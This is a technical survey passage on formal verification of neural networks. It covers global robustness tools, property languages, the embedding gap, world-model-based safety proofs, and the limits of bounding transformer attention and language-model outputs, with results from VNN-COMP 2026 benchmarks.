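Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, tracks two nearby inputs together and aims for tighter bounds. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1 and the two differ by at most 0.1. Giving them independent zonotopes would allow a difference of up to 1. TwoSafe instead writes them with a large shared noise symbol e1 and a small separate one each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2

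y = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

The difference, 0.05·e2 − 0.05·e3, is between −0.1 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that this representation contains exactly the permitted pairs.

TwoSafe propagates three zonotopes through the network, one for each of two inputs and one for their difference. At the output, it uses linear programs to check whether two different classes could both reach the required confidence. If it can't rule this out, it splits a noise symbol and tries again. The resulting cases overlap slightly, so every pair of inputs belongs to at least one of them. Cutting the input box in two and checking each half separately would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

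The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The thresholds tested ranged from 0.6 to 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, predicts bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| LHC, classifies particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
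| HAR, recognises human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (10.8 s) |

Previous work on confidence-based global robustness had covered at most 15 ReLUs. The HAR result is the most striking because the proof covers the entire normalised space of 561 sensor values and took seconds. Training included a penalty that pushed the network's weights towards zero, which probably helped. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.01 made the problem much harder, and at 0.01 TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property for τ = 0.6.

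The ACAS Xu network has fewer inputs but six hidden layers, and its proofs took nearly two hours at the lowest thresholds. The proofs are called "global", but they cover only the input region of Property 1, which is 1/5,000 of the input space.

### A language for these properties

Until 2026, VNN-COMP's property language could refer to only one network and one input at a time. Benchmark designers had to build anything else into the network itself. In an aircraft taxiing benchmark, for example, the output must stay close to a linear function of the input, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, where the format could constrain them. The format was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line mathematical robustness condition takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

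VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, has a formal grammar and type checking, and supports nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. A user can therefore write a property that compares a network's outputs on two inputs, as monotonicity, fairness and global robustness require. Every regular benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new language. Four extended benchmarks, each with 50 instances, used only the new language, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all four, though it may not have solved every instance.

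### No formula for "pedestrian"

A more expressive language helps only if we know how to state the property we want in it. For a pedestrian detector, the obvious property is that, for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, the network reports one. "The network reports one" is a condition on the output, but "x shows a pedestrian" would need a formula that determines this from pixel values. Nobody knows how to write that formula, just as nobody knows how to write one that tells a 2 from a 7.

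The usual substitute is local robustness around a set of labelled photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as approximating the data manifold, the set of inputs the network will receive in operation. A developer could also use a second network to define what counts as a pedestrian. A proof would then show that the two networks agree, including on any image where both are wrong.

"Harm" and "deception" are harder still, because they depend on facts outside the network. If a chatbot writes "the bridge is open", whether this is deceptive depends on whether the bridge is open, what information the chatbot had, and perhaps why it chose those words. The same output to the same input can therefore be honest one day and deceptive the next. A faster verifier would not help, because no condition on the input and output alone can separate these cases. Verifiers of text classifiers usually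 check boxes around sentence embeddings, which has the same limitation.

### The embedding gap

Even when people can state a property precisely, they state it in terms of metres or yes-or-no answers, while the verifier works with the numbers that enter the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two the embedding gap. A program first applies an embedding e, which turns meaningful quantities into network inputs. It then runs the network f and applies an unembedding u, which turns the output back into something meaningful. A proof about the whole program has to connect three claims:

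1. The network f satisfies a condition on its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network that satisfies this condition also satisfies a meaningful property once e and u are attached.
3. Any component with that property makes the whole program safe.

A neural network verifier proves only claim 1. Interactive theorem provers are good at proving claim 3, but neither kind of tool is well suited to claim 2.

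If a program encodes a yes-or-no input as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier usually considers the whole interval between them. A proof over that interval covers both actual values, but a counterexample at 0.5 doesn't show that the property fails, because the input can never be 0.5. Restricting the input to exactly 0 or 1 avoids this problem, but ten such inputs then create 1,024 combinations to check.

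Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, carry out all three steps for a simulated car on a straight road. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car's distance from the centre must stay below 3. A crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's position is off by at most 0.25. A neural network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. It must satisfy

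−1.25 < output + 2·current − previous < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

The limit of 1.25 comes from the car's motion. Without steering or a change in wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last, so its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Steering adds the network's output, and the wind can shift the position by up to 1 metre. Sensor errors can distort "2·current − previous" by up to 0.75 metres. The next position is therefore within 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres of the centre.

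The program rescales readings from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before the network receives them. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the condition becomes a set of inequalities that don't mention the road. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, also called Vehicle, does this translation automatically. The user writes the property in metres, and the tool produces queries for the verifier Marabou, a training objective for the network, and a statement for a theorem prover. The researchers used that prover to prove that the car stays on the road.

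This closes the gap when the embedding is a known formula, such as dividing by eight and adding a half. But how a person in the street becomes an array of pixels depends on light, clothing, weather and a camera. No such tool can translate "pedestrian" into a condition on pixels until somebody formally describes that process.

### Would a model of the world solve the problem?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying an AI system's behaviour by its effects on the world. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

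The car proof is a small example of this approach. Its world model consists of the equations for wind, position and velocity, and its specification is that the car stays within 3 metres of the centre. A richer model could contain pedestrians as objects with positions, and "stay at least a metre from every pedestrian" would then be a simple inequality. The main attraction of the proposal is that people can write conditions on objects and events that they can't write on pixels. A proof would also cover situations that no tester thought of, provided the model includes them.

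Critics doubt that the models can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof applies to the model, not to the world. He adds that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately, and that people often can't measure the starting conditions well enough. In the car example, if the wind changes by 1.5 instead of 1 in one step, the limit on the car's position rises to 3.5 metres, and the car may leave the road even though the proof is still correct.

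Supporters can reply that all engineering relies on models, and that a model can include generous allowances for error. The operator can also monitor whether the assumptions hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they fail. This is a reasonable answer for the car, because its assumptions are about two numbers that can be measured. The answer is much weaker for a model of how people respond to a persuasive message, because nobody knows which numbers to monitor.

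The proposal's world model makes it easier to state what a car should do about pedestrians, but developers would still have to specify what the camera network should detect. The car proof needs a guarantee that the sensor is off by at most 0.25. A car that avoids pedestrians would need a similar guarantee about the network that locates them in camera images, which again requires a definition of which images show a pedestrian and where. Developers could estimate the error rate from test drives, but the result would then be statistical and apply only to similar conditions.

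Dickson also doubts that AI will make formal verification much more powerful before the dangers arrive. The success of Vibecheck, the verifier written by a coding model, is some evidence against this. But VNN-COMP doesn't test whether AI can build a world model accurate enough to rely on, or whether people could tell if it had.

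## How far do these verifiers reach into transformers and language models?

Even if we had a formal condition for deceptive text, a verifier would still have to bound the network that produces the text. Chatbots run on transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and pass information between them through an operation called attention. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies uncertain quantities together. Current tools can prove robustness for some vision transformers with two or three layers. For language models, the rigorous results so far cover attention patterns and single layers, but not the text a model generates.

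### Products of uncertain quantities

A transformer represents each token as a vector. From these vectors, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, using linear maps. It scores the relevance of token j to token i by

score = (query of i · key of j) / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates in each query and key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. When the input varies, the queries and keys both vary, so every score contains products of two uncertain numbers. The weighted sum contains more of them, because the weights and the values vary too.

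Suppose x lies between x_lo and x_hi, and y between y_lo and y_hi. Then (x − x_lo)·(y − y_lo) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound on x·y. The other pairs of limits give a second lower bound and two upper bounds:

x·y ≥ y_lo·x + x_lo·y − x_lo·y_lo

x·y ≥ y_hi·x + x_hi·y − x_hi·y_hi

x·y ≤ y_hi·x + x_lo·y − x_lo·y_hi

x·y ≤ y_lo·x + x_hi·y − x_hi·y_lo

The error of the first bound is (x − x_lo)·(y − y_lo). If both ranges have width w, this error can reach w², so doubling the widths quadruples the maximum error. For a ReLU whose input range has width w and is centred on zero, the upper line is too high by at most w/4, so doubling the width only doubles the maximum error. A small enough region also makes most ReLUs stable, whereas the linear bounds for a product are exact throughout the box only if one of the factors is fixed.

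The errors also add up within each score. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each query and key has 64 coordinates. If each coordinate has a range of width 0.1, the bound on a score can be off by 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08. With ranges of width 1, it can be off by 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 0.08 changes a term by about 8%, while an error of 8 changes it by a factor of nearly 3,000.

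A verifier loses precision when it multiplies two neuron inputs but treats them separately. In the running example, the inputs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so their product is x1² − x2², which lies between −1 and 1 on the square. The separate ranges of z1 and z2, both [−2, 2], only limit the product to between −4 and 4. The first linear bound, −2·z1 − 2·z2 − 4 = −4·x1 − 4, is even looser and can be as low as −8. Averaging the two lower bounds raises the minimum back to −4.

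### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, the weight on either token lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets an upper limit of 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing both by the numerator removes this error, because the weight becomes 1/(1 + exp(score 2 − score 1)). But if the verifier keeps only a separate range for each weight, it still allows both to be 0.88, even though the weights must add up to 1.

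Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. If the coordinates are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and a tiny change in them can change the output a lot. With two coordinates, for example, layer normalisation turns (0.51, 0.49) into roughly (1, −1) and (0.49, 0.51) into roughly (−1, 1). Batch normalisation is much easier to verify because it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, so it is a linear operation and needs no relaxation.

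Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended CROWN-style linear bounds to attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used zonotopes instead in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021).

### The vision transformers of VNN-COMP 2026

A vision transformer treats square patches of an image as tokens. VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark contains two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10. One has two layers and uses four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16. Each has three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow, and followed Shi and colleagues in replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. A proof for these networks therefore does not show how well a tool handles layer normalisation.

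The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed test images correctly. The property to verify is local robustness at a radius of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The designers removed images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a CROWN-like method could already verify. They then chose 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per image.

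| Tool | Proved, of 200 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 |

ACT's perfect result needs independent confirmation. It took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds on each of the first 46 instances, including 23 that no other tool solved. α,β-CROWN needed 55 seconds for one of the other 23. ACT may have found a much better bound, but a fault that makes it accept every instance would produce the same pattern. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers excluded most of the images with counterexamples. Marabou produced false proofs on the same benchmark in 2023.

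If the organisers discarded ACT's proofs, α,β-CROWN would score 100 and Vibecheck about 90. Even then, the best tool would have left 77 of the 200 instances undecided, on networks less than a thousandth the size of GPT-2 small.

### Attention patterns in GPT-2

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do, usually from one input at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether such findings also hold for nearby inputs. They let every coordinate of every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, change by up to a chosen radius. They then try to certify three properties of an attention head:

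- It gives the most weight to the same token or tokens throughout the region.
- A chosen group of tokens always receives at least a given share of the weight.
- The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads them, stays within certain limits.

Their method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can contain products of noise symbols as well as individual symbols. In the example above, it would write z1·z2 as ε1² − ε2². Since each square lies between 0 and 1, this gives the exact range of −1 to 1. The method can also skip softmax when it checks which token gets the most weight, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

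For the other two properties, the method requires the weights to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Without this requirement, the first two weights could tie at 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always has the largest weight.

At all six radii tested on the first layer of a small test transformer, the method certified as many cases as a strong attack failed to break. The share of cases it certified was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points higher than CROWN's.

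The researchers then tested the method on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Earlier work had identified two heads in its first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the same word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this in all 60 and the other in 36. At a radius of 0.0005, the method certified the first head on all 60 sentences and the second on only one. At 0.001, it still certified the first head on 95% of the sentences, but at 0.002 it failed for both. The missing certificates don't prove that the second head's attention shifts, because the method has to relax the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies before attention.

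These regions are very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token replaced, so the region contains no text other than the original. In the small region, the two first-layer heads of a small model called BERT-tiny showed no difference. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a region spanning five paraphrases of a sentence, one head kept its top token in 43–57% of cases and the other in 0–57%.

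### Results for deeper layers rest on samples

For later layers, the method replaces everything before them with a linear approximation around the original input and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that bounds this error rigorously, but for their reported results they estimate it from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2.

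Such an estimate can be too small. Suppose the earlier layers compute ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between −1 and 1. The linear approximation at x = 0 is zero, and its error reaches 0.1 at x = 1. If the largest sampled x is 0.94, the estimated error is 0.04, and doubling it gives only 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound, and 450 tests found no counterexamples. But those tests also rely on sampling, so they don't prove the estimate correct. The rigorous formula would give much looser bounds. On a four-layer test model, the rigorous bound was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

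With the sampled allowance, the paper's method was the only one tested that certified the top token in more than 40% of cases in GPT-2's second layer. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, compared with an upper limit of 90.9% estimated from attacks, and took about 45 minutes per sample.

Even a rigorous certificate of this kind leaves the head's output uncertain. When the same token keeps the largest weight, the size of that weight can still change, and so can the values that the head adds together.

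### Comparing one layer with its interpretable replacement

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a different kind of statement. Neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that people can label, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state at a given layer, and a transcoder reproduces the output of that layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An explanation based on these features is reliable only if the second network computes nearly the same thing as the part of the model it imitates.

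To check this, Ladner and Althoff feed the same internal state to both, subtract one output from the other, and pass the combined network to a verifier. The verifier tries to prove that no coordinate of the difference exceeds a limit δ for any state in a given set. They vary δ to find the smallest value the verifier can prove. An attack gives a lower bound on the true difference.

For GPT-2's layer 1, they certified that the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the model's state by less than 1 in every coordinate. This gap is still large, because altered inputs changed the model's own internal state by similar amounts. The gap grew in later layers, and loose bounds can't fully explain the growth because the attacks also found larger differences there.

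Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a loss based on verified bounds reduced the certified difference by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that current verifiers can't carry a set of inputs through the whole model. Instead, they collect the internal states that altered sentences produce at each layer and take the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing those states. The certificate covers every state in that set, but other altered sentences may produce states outside it. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, propose an abstract domain aimed at large GPT models. With sound rules for every layer of such a model, a verifier would not need to build a new set at each one.

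### From one layer to generated text

A replacement network could match its layer perfectly while the model still wrote something harmful. A guarantee about text would first require bounds through every layer to the final scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A robustness proof for those scores would show that the same token has the highest score for every input in the region.

That would still cover only one step. To write an answer, a program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. A guarantee for a 100-token answer would take 100 proofs, each on a longer input than the last. If each proof had an independent 99% chance of success, all 100 would succeed only about 37% of the time. Chatbots also often choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and the verifier would then have to bound the probabilities of whole answers.

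All 100 proofs together would show only that small changes to one prompt leave the answer unchanged. If that answer is harmful, the answers to the changed prompts are harmful too. A verifier also can't check all prompts one by one, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

### What safeNLP proves about sentences

In VNN-COMP's more modest safeNLP benchmark, verifiers check a small classifier that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other contains medical queries, where bad advice could cause harm. The classifier has to recognise the relevant messages even when users phrase them differently.

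Ladner and colleagues reproduce the designers' description of how they built the properties. For each relevant sentence, the designers made variants by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase it. They used Sentence-BERT, a separate network, to turn the sentences into vectors, which have 30 coordinates in the benchmark. They then found the smallest box containing all the variants' vectors. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class. The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs.

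The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, so it does not bound how far a change in wording can move the vector, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains many points that match none of the variants, as MetaRoom's boxes of pixel ranges do.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. So 61% of the boxes contain a point that the classifier gets wrong, even though the designers had trained it against attacks inside such boxes. But these counterexamples are lists of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would turn into them.

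A proof can also cover sentences it shouldn't. If a sentence with a different meaning falls inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, who include the benchmark's designers, treat this mismatch between boxes and meanings as a form of the embedding gap and propose ways to measure it. Without such a measurement, the 418 proofs can't show how many reworded messages the classifier would handle correctly, and they don't cover the chatbot's reply at all.

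### Certificates for word substitutions

Word-substitution certificates start from actual words instead of sentence vectors. The user lists the acceptable replacements for each word, and the verifier tries to prove that no combination of them changes the prediction. Ten words with five options each give 9,765,625 sentences. If the classifier just adds up a score for each word, the verifier can check them all using only 50 scores, because the worst sentence uses the worst option in every position.

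Interval bounds can cover all combinations of substitutions at once, even though a neural network's output doesn't split into a separate contribution from each position. At each position, the verifier looks up the embeddings of the allowed words or characters and draws a box around them. If three options have the embeddings (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other. The verifier then propagates the boxes for all positions through the network. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), developed certificates of this kind.

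These boxes also contain vectors that don't correspond to any word, but a successful proof covers every sentence on the list because the table of word embeddings is part of the model. Such a proof is therefore a clearer statement about language than a safeNLP proof, though a narrower one. It doesn't cover reordered sentences or any replacement that the user left out.

Ladner and Althoff describe a tighter region, the convex hull of the options' embeddings at each position. With two options, the hull is the line segment between two vectors, whereas a box in GPT-2's 768-dimensional embedding space can have 2^768 corners.

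The guarantee also depends on whether the listed words mean the same thing in context. "Culture", for example, can refer to bacteria in a dish or habits in an office, so a replacement that suits one sentence may be wrong in another.

The robustness property that a verifier tries to prove may be false for a language model. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since a different word can make a different continuation more natural.
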